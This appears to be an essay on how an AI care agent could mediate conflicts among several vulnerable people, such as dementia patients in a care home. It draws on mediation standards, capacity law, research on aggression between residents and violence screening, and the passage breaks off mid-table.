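# How an AI agent should mediate conflicts among several vulnerable people in its care

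## The situation and the terms needed to discuss it

An AI agent is a computer system that can do more than answer questions. It can send messages, switch equipment on and off or steer a robot, and it has some freedom to choose its next step. When several people depend on one agent, in a care home, a family household, a school or a shelter, it will sometimes have to deal with disagreements because it cannot give all of them what they want. For example, two residents may need the same helper, or one child may need the light on to sleep while another needs it off.

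Each person whose interests are at stake in such a conflict is a *party*. A party is *vulnerable* if age, illness, disability, dependence or fear makes them less able than most adults to protect their own interests. Research on the problem is scattered. Professional mediators have written rules for helping people settle disputes, roboticists have built robots that intervene in groups, and computer scientists have begun to test how language models, the text-generating systems behind most current agents, perform with more than one user. Very little of this work involves several vulnerable people and a single agent.

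### A night in a care home

In an invented case, an agent runs the night shift in a small care home. It speaks through a device in each room, reads sensors on the doors, dims the lights and directs one wheeled robot that can keep somebody company. One care worker is in the building. A nurse is on call 20 minutes away.

Ada has dementia and walks at night, often into other people's rooms. She does not mean to frighten anyone, but Ben is afraid of her, with good reason, since he is frail and a fall could put him in hospital. Cora is depressed and asks for company.

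Three kinds of clash can arise during the night. At two o'clock, Cora asks for the robot to sit with her, and Ben asks for it to wait outside his door. This is a clash over a scarce resource, and a second robot would resolve it. An hour later, Ada wants the corridor lights on to see where she is going, while Ben, whose door has a glass panel, wants them off. This is a clash of incompatible preferences, and extra equipment does little to resolve it because the lights cannot be both on and off. Then Ada opens Ben's door, and he gets up, half awake, to push her out. Either of them could fall. In this third kind of clash, one person endangers another, and the agent has to act before it can usefully discuss anything.

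These kinds of conflict overlap in practice. Ben wants the robot at his door because of what Ada might do, so an agent that treats his request only as competition for a scarce robot misses the danger behind it.

### Terms from mediation, law and AI

*Mediation* is help from a third person in reaching a settlement the parties choose themselves. If the agent talks to Ada and Ben about the corridor and both accept a dim lamp near the floor, it has mediated. *Arbitration* is a third person's decision on the dispute. An agent that sends the robot to Cora for half an hour and then to Ben, without their agreement, has arbitrated, even if it explains the plan kindly. A *private session*, or caucus, is a talk between the mediator and one party alone. Ben might admit there that he lies awake listening for Ada's footsteps, which he would be ashamed to say in front of the others.

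A *position* is what a party demands, and an *interest* is the need behind the demand. Ben's position is that somebody should lock Ada in her room. His interest is to sleep without fear, and a door alarm or a room further down the corridor might serve it just as well. Ada's position, if she can put it into words, is that she wants to go out. Her interest could be to use the toilet, find company, or return to a home she left 40 years ago, and the right response differs for each.

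*Capacity* is the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time. Under section 3 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which applies in England and Wales, a person is unable to make a decision if they cannot understand the relevant information, cannot retain it, cannot use or weigh it, or cannot communicate the decision by any means. Under section 2, nobody may infer a lack of capacity merely from a person's age, appearance or condition, so Ada's dementia alone does not show that she lacks capacity. Nor does her failure to follow a complicated explanation, if she could follow a simple one. Coventry City Council's public guide, *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, says the law is for people who cannot make a particular decision at a particular time. At three in the morning Ada may be able to choose between tea and milk but unable to weigh the risk of walking in on a frightened man, and by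 breakfast she may be able to do both.

The last term, *principal*, comes from work on AI and means a person whose instructions the agent should act on. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how the company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, distinguishes principals from people whose interests deserve weight but whose instructions do not bind the model. For example, when Claude translates a conversation, the person who asked for the translation is a principal and the other speaker is not, though Claude should still care about that speaker's wellbeing. In the care home, the manager and the care worker are principals, and so is Cora when she asks for her own lamp. Ben is not a principal when he orders the agent to keep Ada in her room, but the agent should still give his fear full weight. Ada may have the most to lose even if she gives no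 instructions all night.

### What an ordinary mediator can take for granted

Ordinary mediation assumes that the mediator is an outsider with no power over the parties, and that the parties are adults who have agreed to take part. The usual American statement of the mediator's role is the *Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators* (2005), which the American Arbitration Association, the American Bar Association and the Association for Conflict Resolution adopted together. Its governing principle is self-determination, which means that each party makes free and informed choices about the process and the outcome, including who mediates and whether to leave. Ben did not choose the agent and cannot easily leave.

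A mediator under these standards must also avoid conflicts of interest, which can arise from any past or present relationship with a participant that reasonably raises doubts about impartiality. The mediator must disclose the relationship and continue only if all parties agree. The agent has a relationship with everyone in the building. It has reminded Ben to drink every evening for months, and it remembers what Cora told it last week. It can easily disclose these relationships, but Ada may not be able to understand what she would be agreeing to.

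The agent also has power over the people in the dispute. It controls the robot, the lights and its own attention, and Cora knows this. If it suggests that she give up her turn with the robot, she may agree even without a threat, because she does not want to fall out with the one who decides about tomorrow night. The Model Standards treat mixing mediation with any other professional role as problematic, and a mediator needs the parties' informed consent to take on a second role in the same dispute. The agent has several roles from the start, because it cares for the parties, hands out the resource and will probably arbitrate if they cannot agree. It can at least tell them before the talk begins that it will decide if they do not, so that they don't think the outcome is entirely up to them.

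An ordinary mediator who cannot be impartial withdraws. The agent can stop mediating and hand the case to the care worker, with the facts she needs to act, but it must keep looking after Ben until the nurse arrives.

Some people who want such machines do not want them to be impartial in the mediator's sense. *Assistive robots for the social management of health* (Chita-Tegmark and Scheutz, 2020) discusses a study of family members caring for people with dementia. These carers hoped that a robot would act as a neutral third party and also get the person to do unwanted things, such as take medication, exercise or stop eating unhealthy food. The two wishes conflict, because a robot that enforces the carer's wishes has taken the carer's side, perhaps for good medical reasons, and the person with dementia then has no neutral third party.

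The contrast has limits. Under the Model Standards, if a party has difficulty understanding or taking part, the mediator should look for adjustments that would make self-determination possible. Insiders also mediate in many American schools, where pupils help other pupils resolve their conflicts, a practice known as peer mediation. The agent's position therefore does not rule out mediation, but the agent cannot gain the parties' trust by being an outsider, and their agreement is weaker evidence of what they want than the agreement of two adults who were free to leave.

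### From one user to several

A chatbot with one user may have to guess what that user wants, but it doesn't have to weigh those wishes against another person's. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "single-user assumption" for organizing information and authority around one primary user. It reviews 58 studies in which such assistants came to involve other people. Some of these people used the assistant themselves, while others were "non-users", who never operate the assistant but whose speech, data or surroundings it takes in. One resulting error is treating another person's speech as the user's own. For example, if Ada is with Ben in his room and asks for the light to go off, a system that attributes every voice to the room's occupant will turn off the light and record the request as Ben's.

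The assumption comes from training. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, note that the usual training format has a single slot for "the user", so when several people speak, the software writes all their names and words into that slot. Later training on human preferences typically reduces them to a single reward score. Neither step represents Ben's goals separately from Cora's. Yang and colleagues suspect that a model without a rule for conflicts may favour whoever words a request most assertively or whichever story dominates the conversation. If that is right, it would disadvantage Ada, who can hardly put her case, and anyone too frightened to insist.

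They also ran tests on 26 models. In one, an office assistant received requests from employees of different rank and had to work out which to follow, then carry those out. Models did worse when the requests conflicted than when they were compatible. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 86% to 62% on carrying out instructions. Stronger models lost less. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 94.2% to 86.8%, and GLM-5.3, the best on average, from 94.2% to 91.2%. The trend is encouraging, but the test's rules settled the hardest question, whose request should take priority, in favor of the higher-ranking employee. Yang and colleagues say they measured compliance with a given policy and left the general weighing of people's preferences to later work. No resident of the care home outranks another, so the agent there would need some other rule to follow.

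A home can try to supply one by instruction, for example by telling the agent to put privacy first at night. *RobotValues* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) gives reason to doubt that the agent will follow the instruction. The study uses 8,707 household scenes in which a robot could plausibly take several actions, each favouring different human values. In one, water has spilled in a hallway where a woman crouches in tears, and the robot can mop the floor or comfort her. Ten models that roboticists use for planning tended to favour safety and fitting in with people's routines, and seldom put privacy first. When told to prioritize a value that went against these defaults, the models chose a wrong action 80% of the time on average. The scenes and the people's reactions are synthetic, and about 61% of the images show just one person, while only 5.7% show three or more. The result is therefore stronger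 evidence about clashes between values than about clashes between people, but a model that cannot follow an instructed priority in these simpler scenes is unlikely to follow one with Ada, Ben and Cora.

### Care agents and robot mediators so far

In late 2026, agents can do only parts of this work. The systems described here remind, prompt and converse, but none runs a night shift. ABC News reported in *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) on Brian Marquis, who has dementia, and his wife Brenda, who uses a motorized wheelchair. They share their New Hampshire apartment with a wheeled robot that comes out several times a day to lead Brian through an exercise video or remind him to eat or drink. For many older adults the nearest equivalent is a voice assistant. Some companies sell tabletop companions such as ElliQ, while humanoid robots remain far from useful in most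 homes and could hurt a frail person by falling over. In *The Promises and Challenges for Ethical Carebots*, Respess, Blalock and Lobaton describe a pilot in which 11 older adults and nine family carers met Sava, a humanoid robot for conversation and emotional support. They argue that such robots need explicit guidance for when commands conflict. A German project plans to rebuild Workerbot9, a robot already in series production, to support care staff and entertain patients, according to Müller in *So soll dieser Roboter künftig Pflegekräfte entlasten und Patienten unterhalten*. Chen and colleagues note that assistants without a body are also used in family conversations and friends' group planning.

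Researchers have tried out robots as mediators, though mostly for people other than vulnerable people in care. *Social Mediation through Robots* (Weisswange, Javed and colleagues, 2024) found 89 distinct designs in papers published up to September 2023. It defined mediation broadly, as any deliberate attempt by a robot to change how people in a group deal with one another. Half of the designs were for exactly two people. Seven papers dealt with groups that included people with special health conditions, and only one study was about supporting a group engaged in caregiving. Three papers concerned conflicts over resources, one about the break-up of a merged company and two about children who wanted the same toy.

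The toy studies come closest to Cora and Ben's dispute over the robot. In one, Shen, Slovak and Jung placed a small robot beside preschool children at play. When a quarrel began, the robot interrupted with a noise and then guided the children towards a solution. The children resolved significantly more conflicts constructively than with a robot that did not intervene, and they were more likely to succeed if they had paused after the interruption. However, a person was operating the robot, as Shrestha, Dukkipati and colleagues explain in *Exploring Socially Assistive Peer Mediation Robots for Teaching Conflict Resolution* (2026). The study therefore supports interrupting and then guiding, but provides little evidence about whether a machine can recognize when to do so.

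The company study also used a remote-controlled robot, which Druckman and colleagues compared with a human mediator and a screen-based system. *What Could a Social Mediator Robot Do?* (Weisswange, Javed and colleagues, 2023) reports that the robot had a good effect on the number and type of agreements and left participants more satisfied with the outcome. One possible reason is that people see a robot as neutral. Weisswange and colleagues list perceived neutrality among a robot's possible advantages over a human mediator. They add that a robot may belong to one member of the group and serve mainly that person's interests, which is relevant here because the care home's agent belongs to the home.

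Human control was common. Researchers used it in 20 of the 49 designs they tested in laboratories and in three of the ten they tested in something like the intended setting. Many designs were for established groups, but researchers often tested them on strangers, frequently students, who would not have to see each other again. About a tenth of the designs detected conflict, for instance from the volume of speech or from one person interfering with another's task. Weisswange and colleagues found none that explicitly reacted to the emotional state of a person or a group. A robot that monitors volume would detect Ben shouting at Ada but not the hours he spent lying awake before she came in.

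## Stopping harm when one person endangers another

When Ben does shout, mediation has to wait. It depends on people being able to take their time and turn down an offer, and a man can do neither while someone is gripping his arm. He might agree to anything to make her let go. Mistakes are also more serious here. If the agent handles the quarrel over the corridor lights badly, it can try again the next evening, but an old person who breaks a hip may never walk again.

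One vulnerable person can fatally injure another with little force. McKnight's Senior Living, a trade publication, reported on a study of 101 fatal incidents between residents of care facilities. Most happened in common areas, and they were usually described as a "push". Head injuries were the most common result, followed by hip fractures, and victims died 17 days later on average. An agent that waits for something resembling a serious attack before it intervenes will often be too late.

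Safety takes priority only while the danger lasts. Once Ada is back in the corridor and calm, Ben's fear of tomorrow night is still serious, but the agent should address it through planning and discussion. The emergency no longer justifies making decisions for Ada without consulting her.

### Aggression between care-home residents

Researchers have studied this danger most closely in care homes, where they call it resident-to-resident aggression. *Resident-to-resident aggression in Norwegian nursing homes* (Botngård, Eide and colleagues, 2020) explains that many researchers avoid the word "abuse" because it implies intent, which a person with dementia may not have. In the paper's survey of 3,693 nursing staff, 88.8% had seen at least one incident in the past year, and 69.4% had seen a physical one.

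Estimates of how many assisted-living residents are involved in aggression depend on what researchers count. Assisted living is the American term for homes that offer meals, personal care and round-the-clock supervision, with fewer staff than a nursing home. *Resident-to-resident elder mistreatment (R-REM) intervention for direct care staff in assisted living* (Teresi, Silver and colleagues, 2020) cites an analysis of a 2010 national survey in which 7.6% of residents had been physically aggressive towards other residents or staff within 30 days. *Estimated Prevalence of Resident-to-Resident Aggression in Assisted Living* (Pillemer, Teresi and colleagues, 2024) covers only aggression among residents. It draws on interviews, observation, records and staff incident slips for 930 people in 14 New York facilities. Within a month, 15.2% of residents were involved in an incident, usually a verbal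 one, and 4.4% in a physical one. At those rates, a home with 30 residents would have four or five people involved in incidents every month, about one of them in a physical incident. The overall rate was 22.5% in memory-care units, which house people with dementia, and 10.3% elsewhere. Residents who could walk were also involved more often than those who could not.

Official records miss nearly all aggression between residents. Of the 217 residents whom Pillemer and colleagues linked to an incident over a year, only 11 appeared in the facilities' own incident and accident reports. Part of the reason may be that staff are used to it. In *Elder abuse and neglect*, a focus-group study, nursing-home managers described aggression between residents as their biggest abuse problem, yet some thought residents had to accept the risk. An agent that learned about a home from its incident file would start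 out unaware of most of the aggression there.

The aggressor in an incident usually needs something and cannot ask for it, according to Eilon Caspi, a researcher quoted in Jordan Rau's investigation for Michigan Public, *Violence repeatedly erupts in dementia care despite warnings, inspections show* (2026). People who can no longer describe pain, infection or the side effects of a medicine may shout or push instead. Noise, close quarters and unfamiliar carers add to the strain. One man in a Virginia home had chronic back pain and could answer yes-or-no questions, but he could not tell anyone that he hurt. His behaviour usually changed when he had a urinary infection. According to the home's incident report, a resident named Linda Twiddy screamed that he had pushed and kicked her. Her son says she never walked again. Some hostility has other causes. *Exploring the role of race and ethnicity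 in resident-to-resident aggression*, based on talks with 81 staff at two American facilities, describes harassment and violence connected with race, much of which homes probably overlook.

Caspi says that the vast majority of incidents have warning signs, from months to seconds beforehand, but the study of fatal incidents found no explicit trigger in 47 of its 101 cases. Both can be true, because an incident with no obvious trigger in the last minute may still follow weeks of trouble.

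In 2025, Gladys Lynch, aged 96, died in Minnesota five days after another resident of her care home came into her room and pushed her, causing her to fall. The woman had been coming in for weeks, and Lynch's daughter, who watched through a web camera, had told the home. Aides had repeatedly reported the woman's aggression, and a nurse had warned the woman's doctor that it was only a matter of time before she hurt someone. The home promised to lock Lynch's door but did not do so consistently. Michigan Public reports that the state found the home responsible for neglect and that the home has asked the state to reconsider. More detection alone would have added little in this case, because several people had already noticed the danger.

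Elsewhere, an agent's constant presence could help, because Botngård and colleagues note that incidents often happen when no staff are there, and mostly in the afternoon or evening. Taiwanese rules described in *Experiences of person-centered care for sundown syndrome among nurses and nurse aides* require only one aide for every 15 residents of a dementia unit at night. Studies disagree about whether bedrooms or shared spaces are more dangerous. Yan and colleagues, as summarized by HMP Global Learning Network, found that unprovoked aggression was most likely inside a resident's room, so Ben's door is a sensible place for a sensor.

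### The ladder of responses

The agent should take the least restrictive step that will stop the harm. The steps below are for a night when Ada has come into Ben's room, and they run from least to most restrictive.

| Step | Cost to Ada | Cost to Ben | What an agent without a body can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the trigger | Small, unless the trigger is something she wants | He may have to give up a sound, a light or an object for a while | Turn off a television, change the lighting, ask Ben to let her hold the object |
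| Distract | She drops what she was trying to do, and the need behind it may return | He waits while she gets the attention | Play a song she knows, put on a favourite programme |
| Speak calmly | Small, though a voice from nowhere may frighten her | He may feel that nobody is taking his side | Use names and short sentences, and address one person at a time |
| Separate | She cannot stay where she chose to be | He may have to leave his own room | Light a way out, ask Ben to step back; it cannot pull anyone apart |
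| Call staff | Someone may put hands on her, and her file will record an aggressive incident | He has to wait, and loses some privacy | Call at once with the place, the people and the danger, then keep talking to both |
| Call emergency services | Strangers, perhaps a hospital, perhaps the loss of her place in the home | The same upheaval if he is hurt, and more strangers in his room if he is not | Ring, give the address and medical facts, unlock the front door |

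This ranks the steps by how restrictive they are, but the agent should often act in a different order. Lynch pressed the alert pendant round her neck repeatedly while the other woman was in her room, and when aides arrived 13 minutes after the first press, Lynch was on the floor. Because help can take this long, an agent that detects physical contact, a blocked exit or a raised stick should call staff first and try the milder steps while they are on their way. If Ada has wandered out again before the care worker arrives, the worker has only walked down the corridor unnecessarily. But she may have left someone else half-dressed to come, and if the agent calls her for every raised voice, she will begin to ignore it.

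Distraction works best when the agent already knows the person. One aide at the Virginia home testified that aides could sometimes calm the man with back pain by turning on the television so he could watch his football team, the New England Patriots. Football would help Ada only if she liked it, so the agent needs to ask her family and regular carers in advance what usually settles her.

Lynch's case also shows that a trigger can appear at the last moment. The woman was almost out the door when she reached for an object, and Lynch put up her hands to block her. The slap and the push followed. Lynch, who was 96 and frightened, can't be blamed for defending her things, but an agent in the room could have told her to let the object go and promised to have someone get it back.

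Someone who comes to help can also get hurt. *Training Programs for Dementia Care Staff and Aggression in Nursing Homes* draws on a survey in which 40.8% of nursing-home dementia staff reported physical aggression from residents with dementia, so the agent should warn the care worker if Ada is holding a walking stick. Calling emergency services can have serious consequences for a resident. Michigan Public reports that homes in extreme situations may send a resident to a psychiatric hospital or evict them. The agent must still call when somebody has a head injury, but it should ask for an ambulance and describe the resident who caused the injury as a confused person who needs care, not as a criminal. Whether anyone should later report the incident to the authorities is a separate decision.

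The ladder leaves out sedation, which only a clinician should start. Doctors often prescribe antipsychotics for aggression, but these drugs can increase the risk of falls, strokes and death.

### The SEARCH procedure and its trials

American researchers developed SEARCH, a six-step procedure for care staff. The National Center on Elder Abuse's *Resident-To-Resident Aggression in Long-Term Care Settings* lists the steps as Support, Evaluate, Act, Report, Care plan and Help to avoid.

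*Support* covers every resident involved, so somebody comforts Ada as well as Ben. To *evaluate* is to work out who took part, directly or indirectly, and what led up to the event. Staff might check whether the corridor was dark, whether Ada needed the toilet, or whether Ben had shouted at her that afternoon. Staff should *act* immediately, even though it is the third letter. *Report* means documenting the event under the home's rules. Advancing Smartly's *Bullying among older adults* (2017) specifies telling the supervising nurse and the administrator, contacting the families where appropriate, and entering the event in the resident's care plan.

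The *care plan* step covers both people, including the one who started the conflict, and includes a medical or psychiatric evaluation. For Ada, that should mean checking for pain or infection. In the *help to avoid* step, all staff check that shared rooms have enough staff and are not too crowded, explain dementia to the other residents, and keep apart people who have clashed before. The National Center on Elder Abuse also suggests barriers that discourage people from entering a room but don't restrain them.

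An agent without a body could do much of the reporting, which staff often skip even after they step in. It could also help with the evaluation by comparing the times of door openings, noise and lighting changes. It cannot examine Ada, so a nurse has to decide what goes into her care plan.

Teresi and colleagues built SEARCH into a staff course of three sessions, on recognizing aggression, managing it and recording it. The second session includes a 25-minute film in which actors play an assault, an insult and someone rummaging uninvited through another person's room. The film shows a poor staff response and a better one to each. Nursing home staff knew more after the course, and they recognized and reported more aggression than staff who had not taken it. Falls and injuries are therefore a better measure of success than the number of reported incidents, because better-trained staff report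 more of what was already happening, as would an agent that logs everything.

A cluster-randomized trial published in 2018 used that measure. It randomly assigned whole units within four nursing homes to the training or to usual care. The trial covered 1,201 residents, 601 in the training group and 600 in the usual-care group, and collected data at the start and after six and 12 months. The net reduction in falls and injuries was 5%, or about ten fewer events a year in an average-sized home. The difference was not statistically significant, which the researchers attributed to the trial being too small to detect a modest effect reliably. The result is consistent with either a useful benefit or no benefit.

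The second trial tested the course in assisted living and randomized whole facilities. Those in the usual-care group were to receive the training after the 12-month follow-up. The researchers planned for 12 facilities and 1,050 residents, but 14 facilities and 930 residents took part. The main outcome was again falls, accidents and injuries. Teresi and colleagues published the trial in January 2026 as *A Staff Intervention Targeting Resident-to-Resident Aggression in Assisted Living*. According to the registry entry, which Syfrah (2017) reproduces, a large amount of data was missing at the final wave, partly because of COVID. The missing data affected the part of the trial on injuries and quality of life, so the trial is weak evidence for or against an effect on injuries.

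SEARCH is therefore a sensible checklist. There is good evidence that training staff in it makes them notice more, but only weak evidence that it keeps people from getting hurt. Both trials tested trained humans, so they don't show whether Ada would respond to a voice from a device as she does to an aide she knows.

### Who bears the cost of keeping them apart

Separating Ada and Ben for ten minutes is easy to justify, but keeping them apart from then on is harder because somebody has to give something up and neither is to blame.

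Moving Ada might help, since the danger comes from her and a room near the staff could suit her, but it could also confuse her further or pass the danger to another neighbour. A nursing home in Banning, California, moved Sam Timaloa, who had dementia and could not bear noise, eight times in four months. The moves did nothing about the noise, and the last one put him in with Attilio Cecchetto, 92, whose dementia made him moan and yell. Cecchetto died of injuries to his face, and a police officer testified that Timaloa admitted punching him twice because he was too loud. Timaloa has pleaded not guilty, and the home's owner denies negligence. State regulators fined the home for, among other things, ignoring Timaloa's known dislike of noise when it assigned rooms.

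Ben, unlike Ada, can probably understand the reasons for a move and accept or refuse it. This makes him easier to ask, and a home could end up always asking the resident who is able to agree. Residents would also learn that they may lose their room if they complain. But if Ben wants to be further from Ada, the home should not keep him where he is on principle.

Restricting Ada protects Ben most directly. But locking her in her bedroom would leave whatever need got her out of bed unmet. Having an aide stay with her is less restrictive, but many homes lack the staff, and some American assisted-living facilities tell the family to hire one at a cost of thousands of dollars a month.

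The home can take on some of the burden instead. It could put a barrier across Ben's doorway that Ada is unlikely to pass, light the way to her toilet, or pay for another aide at night. These measures burden the residents least, so the home should try them first. If they fail, it could offer Ben a move that he is free to refuse, then consider moving Ada to a room that avoids her known triggers. As a last step, it could restrict Ada, but only to prevent a specific danger and only while that danger lasts. Although the agent works for the home, it should tell the manager about options that cost the home money, even if nobody asks. It should not impose any lasting measure itself.

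### What the conjoined twins case permits

In 2000, English judges faced an extreme version of this problem. Jodie and Mary were conjoined twins. Mary's heart and lungs could not keep her alive, so she depended on blood that Jodie's heart pumped through a shared artery. Doctors expected Jodie's heart to fail within three to six months, or perhaps a little longer, and then both twins would die. Surgery to separate them would give Jodie the prospect of a fairly normal life but kill Mary within minutes. The parents, devout Catholics who regarded the twins as equal, refused consent. The hospital obtained a declaration that it could lawfully operate, and three Court of Appeal judges upheld it in *In re A (Children) (Conjoined Twins)* (2001).

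English law requires a court to treat a child's welfare as paramount, which is impossible when two children's interests are opposed. Lord Justice Ward thought the court would be abdicating its duty if it declined to decide, so he looked for the least detrimental alternative. He held that the twins' lives had equal value, and he compared what the operation would do for each child in her actual condition. Jodie stood to survive, and Mary, whom nobody could save, would die some months sooner. He added that the doctors still owed Mary a duty of care, and had to spare her pain and preserve her dignity until she died.

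The judges agreed on the outcome but gave different reasons why the operation would not be murder. Ward compared it to defending others against an attacker too young to be guilty, such as a six-year-old firing a gun in a playground. Brooke recalled in a 2005 lecture that he and Lord Justice Robert Walker rejected that analogy (Brooke 2015, *My Talk about the Conjoined Twins case*). Walker relied on the purpose of the surgery, which was to save Jodie, not to kill Mary. Brooke relied on necessity. He had to answer an objection from an 1884 case about shipwrecked sailors who killed and ate the ship's boy: who should judge such a necessity, and how would they compare lives? Brooke answered that nobody had to select a victim in this case, because Mary was already going to die early from her useless heart and lungs.

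Part of this reasoning is useful in a care home. An agent with duties to both Ada and Ben cannot excuse inaction by pointing out that the duties conflict. It should compare how each option would affect each of them, and never weigh the worth of a life with dementia against that of a life without it. Whichever option it chooses, it is still responsible for caring for the person who loses out.

The permission to sacrifice one person's interests so completely does not extend to Ada and Ben. Ward limited it to cases in which one person cannot survive unless a second dies, the second's continued existence will inevitably kill the first within a short time, and the second could never live independently under any treatment. Ada and Ben can both go on living. Harm between them is possible but not inevitable, and a lamp or another aide may reduce the risk. Citing the case to justify locking Ada in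 would ignore the condition on which it rests, that there was no other way.

The court also had safeguards that no agent has at night. It heard the appeal over five days, each twin had her own lawyers, and twelve barristers were involved by the end. Nobody represents Ada at two in the morning, so the agent should take only steps that staff can reverse by breakfast.

### The first five minutes

Suppose the sensor on Ben's door registers an opening at 2 a.m. Ben shouts that Ada is holding his arm. He is half out of bed and pulling away from her, the care worker is at the far end of the building, and the robot is with Cora. The following sequence applies the ladder to this situation, but no trial has tested it. The sequence should be the same if Ben were holding Ada, though only testing can show whether a given model would treat them alike.

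1. In the first ten seconds the agent calls the care worker and tells her that Ada is in Ben's room, that she is gripping his arm, and whether it has any sign of a fall. This comes first because it cannot make her walk any shorter later.
2. It brings up a soft light in the room and a brighter one in the corridor, so that both can see and Ada has an obvious way out. Full brightness all at once might startle her. It leaves the door unlocked.
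3. It speaks to Ben, who is more likely to follow an instruction. It asks him to sit back on the bed and stop pulling, because pulling could bring both of them down. If Ada wants something he is holding, he should let her have it for now.
4. It then says Ada's name and asks one question that she can answer with yes or no, such as whether she needs the toilet. If Ben says that she is gripping harder, the agent stops talking and plays a song she knows through a device outside the room.
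5. It leaves the robot with Cora. A machine in the doorway would give two unsteady people something to trip over.
6. If the care worker has not answered within 30 seconds, it calls her again and rings the on-call nurse, who can advise by phone. It calls an ambulance at once if either of them falls and cannot get up, hits their head, bleeds heavily or stops responding. If no worker can come and the struggle goes on, it calls emergency services even without an injury.
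7. When the care worker comes in, perhaps two minutes after the call, the agent tells her briefly what it has tried and then goes quiet, so that Ada has only one voice to follow. The worker frees Ben's arm, checks both of them for injuries, takes Ada to the toilet and looks for signs of pain.
8. For the rest of the five minutes it keeps Ben company through the device in his room. It asks whether his arm still hurts and whether he wants the door shut, and tells him that it will alert the care worker if the door opens again. It does not promise that Ada will stay away, since it cannot guarantee that. If Cora asks about the shouting, it tells her that the care worker is dealing with it. It also writes down the times, keeping what it heard apart from what it inferred.

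The agent does not ask for an apology or bring up the question of rooms, because Ben is shaken, Ada may not know what has happened, and neither will be in a state to agree to anything before morning.

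## Deciding whether the conflict can be mediated at all

By breakfast nobody is in danger, but two disputes remain from the night. Ben and Cora both want the robot in the small hours, and Ben wants someone to keep Ada out of his room. An agent could try to mediate both. It would probably get some agreement in the second, since Ada says yes to most things when someone asks her kindly, but it must first find out whether her agreement would mean anything.

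The closest evidence comes from family mediation, where a mediator helps separating parents settle matters such as custody. *Detecting Intimate Partner Violence in Family and Divorce Mediation* (Ballard, Holtzworth-Munroe and colleagues, 2011) notes that studies commonly find reports of violence between the parents in as many as 50% to 60% of cases. The comparison is limited because these parents are adults who are leaving each other, while Ada and Ben will still see each other at lunch.

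### Four conditions

Mediation makes sense only if each party takes part freely, has the capacity for this particular decision, can say no without punishment, and will be safe afterwards.

To check that Ben is taking part freely, the agent should ask him alone and offer a real alternative. A polite man may find it hard to say no to "Would you like to talk this over with Cora?" If the agent asks whether he would rather talk it over or have the care worker draw up a timetable, he can choose either without offending anybody. If he would rather have someone else decide, the agent should not try to change his mind. It can settle something as small as who gets half an hour with the robot, and pass anything bigger to staff.

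Checking capacity takes more care. Under the Mental Capacity Act, nobody may treat a person as unable to decide until they have taken all practicable steps to help. A person who soon forgets the information can still have capacity, provided they remember it long enough to choose. So the agent should ask Ada at her best time of day, offer one choice at a time and let her explain in her own words what she would be agreeing to. It should also ask the opposite question. If she says yes both to keeping a gate across Ben's door and to taking it away, she is being polite and has not made a decision. The agent should stop if she does badly on these checks. Even if she does well, that does not show she has capacity for a decision as serious as changing rooms. A nurse or doctor who knows her should judge that.

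If Ada cannot decide even with help, a representative can speak for her, such as a relative with legal authority or an independent advocate. The Act requires whoever decides for her to act in her best interests and consider her wishes. A daughter who is paying for the home may have her own interests, and the agent should ask about them before relying on her. The daughter and Ben may agree on a good care plan, but the agent should not record their agreement as Ada's consent.

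The easiest way to find out whether a party can refuse safely is to ask what would happen if they did. If Cora is afraid of falling out with the agent, the agent can tell her that tomorrow's turn with the robot does not depend on today's answer, and then keep its word. If she fears the other party, a decision by staff may protect her better than a settlement would, because she will not be the one who refused.

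The agent may know more than an outside mediator about whether people will be safe afterwards, because it knows who sleeps near whom and what happened after the last quarrel. Sometimes it is enough to change the process, for example by using separate rooms or having a supporter sit with the weaker party. But if a settlement would leave someone alone with a person who has hurt them, the agent should hand the case to the staff member responsible.

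### How coercive control makes an agreement look voluntary

Coercive control is a pattern of behaviour in which one person governs another's daily life, for example by demanding obedience or deciding when she may go out. It may involve little violence, since the memory of one beating can be enough to make her obey.

Suppose a disabled woman and her husband ask a household agent to help them share their adapted car. She needs it every Tuesday for physiotherapy. When she contradicts him in front of others, he stops speaking to her for days and pretends to forget to help her out of bed. So she works out beforehand what he will put up with, and asks for every other Tuesday. He agrees at once and offers to drive her. Nobody has made a threat, the proposal was hers, and both say they are happy with it. But she gave up half the Tuesdays she needs before the talk began, so a transcript would show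 her husband being generous and no sign of the pressure on her.

If a woman plays down her demand in front of her husband and the two then agree, an agent that judges its success by agreement would count this as a good result. Asking about the need behind her demand may not help, because she will play that down too. The agent would do better to compare what she asks for in front of him with what she asks for alone, and with what her physiotherapist has prescribed. Before asking her privately, it has to know who can read her answers, because the question may put her in danger if her husband runs the account.

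Ballard and colleagues describe the same worry about divorce mediation, that a victim may "lose" the negotiation and accept terms that leave her and the children at risk. They cite research that found little difference between the mediated agreements of violent and non-violent couples, even on supervised visits. If mediation reliably protected victims, we would expect the violent couples' agreements to include more supervision.

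### What mediators miss when they do not ask

Mediators often fail to notice violence, even with training. Ballard and colleagues tested this with 61 cases at two Indiana clinics, where law students mediated most of the cases. The mediators had taken a 40-hour course and received further training on partner violence every semester. They checked criminal records, asked about past conflict and asked whether the parents were comfortable sitting together. In a randomly chosen half of the cases, the parents also filled in a questionnaire about specific acts. The mediators did not see it. Parents reported violence in 20 of those cases, and the mediators failed to identify it in 11 of the 20. The severity and frequency of the violence did not predict whether the mediators noticed it.

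Whether people disclose violence depends a lot on how they are asked. In a study of couples in marital therapy that Ballard and colleagues describe, 6% of wives mentioned violence when they listed the main problems in their marriage. When therapists asked each spouse separately whether there was any violence, 44% said yes, and 53% reported some when given a list of specific acts.

The *Mediator's Assessment of Safety Issues and Concerns Version 4 (MASIC-4)* (2020) applies this finding. It is a structured interview that a trained person holds with each party separately before mediation. The interviewer asks 37 questions about what the other person has done, ever and in the past year, such as hitting, stalking, threats and attempts at control. Further questions cover injury and fear, including fear of what the other parent will do because of something said in mediation. Nobody has to report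 their own violence, which could incriminate them. MASIC-4 recommends looking at court or police records first, where possible.

*Detection of Intimate Partner Violence and Recommendation for Joint Family Mediation* (Rossi, Holtzworth-Munroe and colleagues, 2015) compared the MASIC with a more general set of questions at a court mediation service in Washington, D.C. The researchers randomly assigned cases involving 741 people to one or the other.

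| What people reported | MASIC | General questions |
|---|---|---|
| Physical violence by the other party | 55% | 39% |
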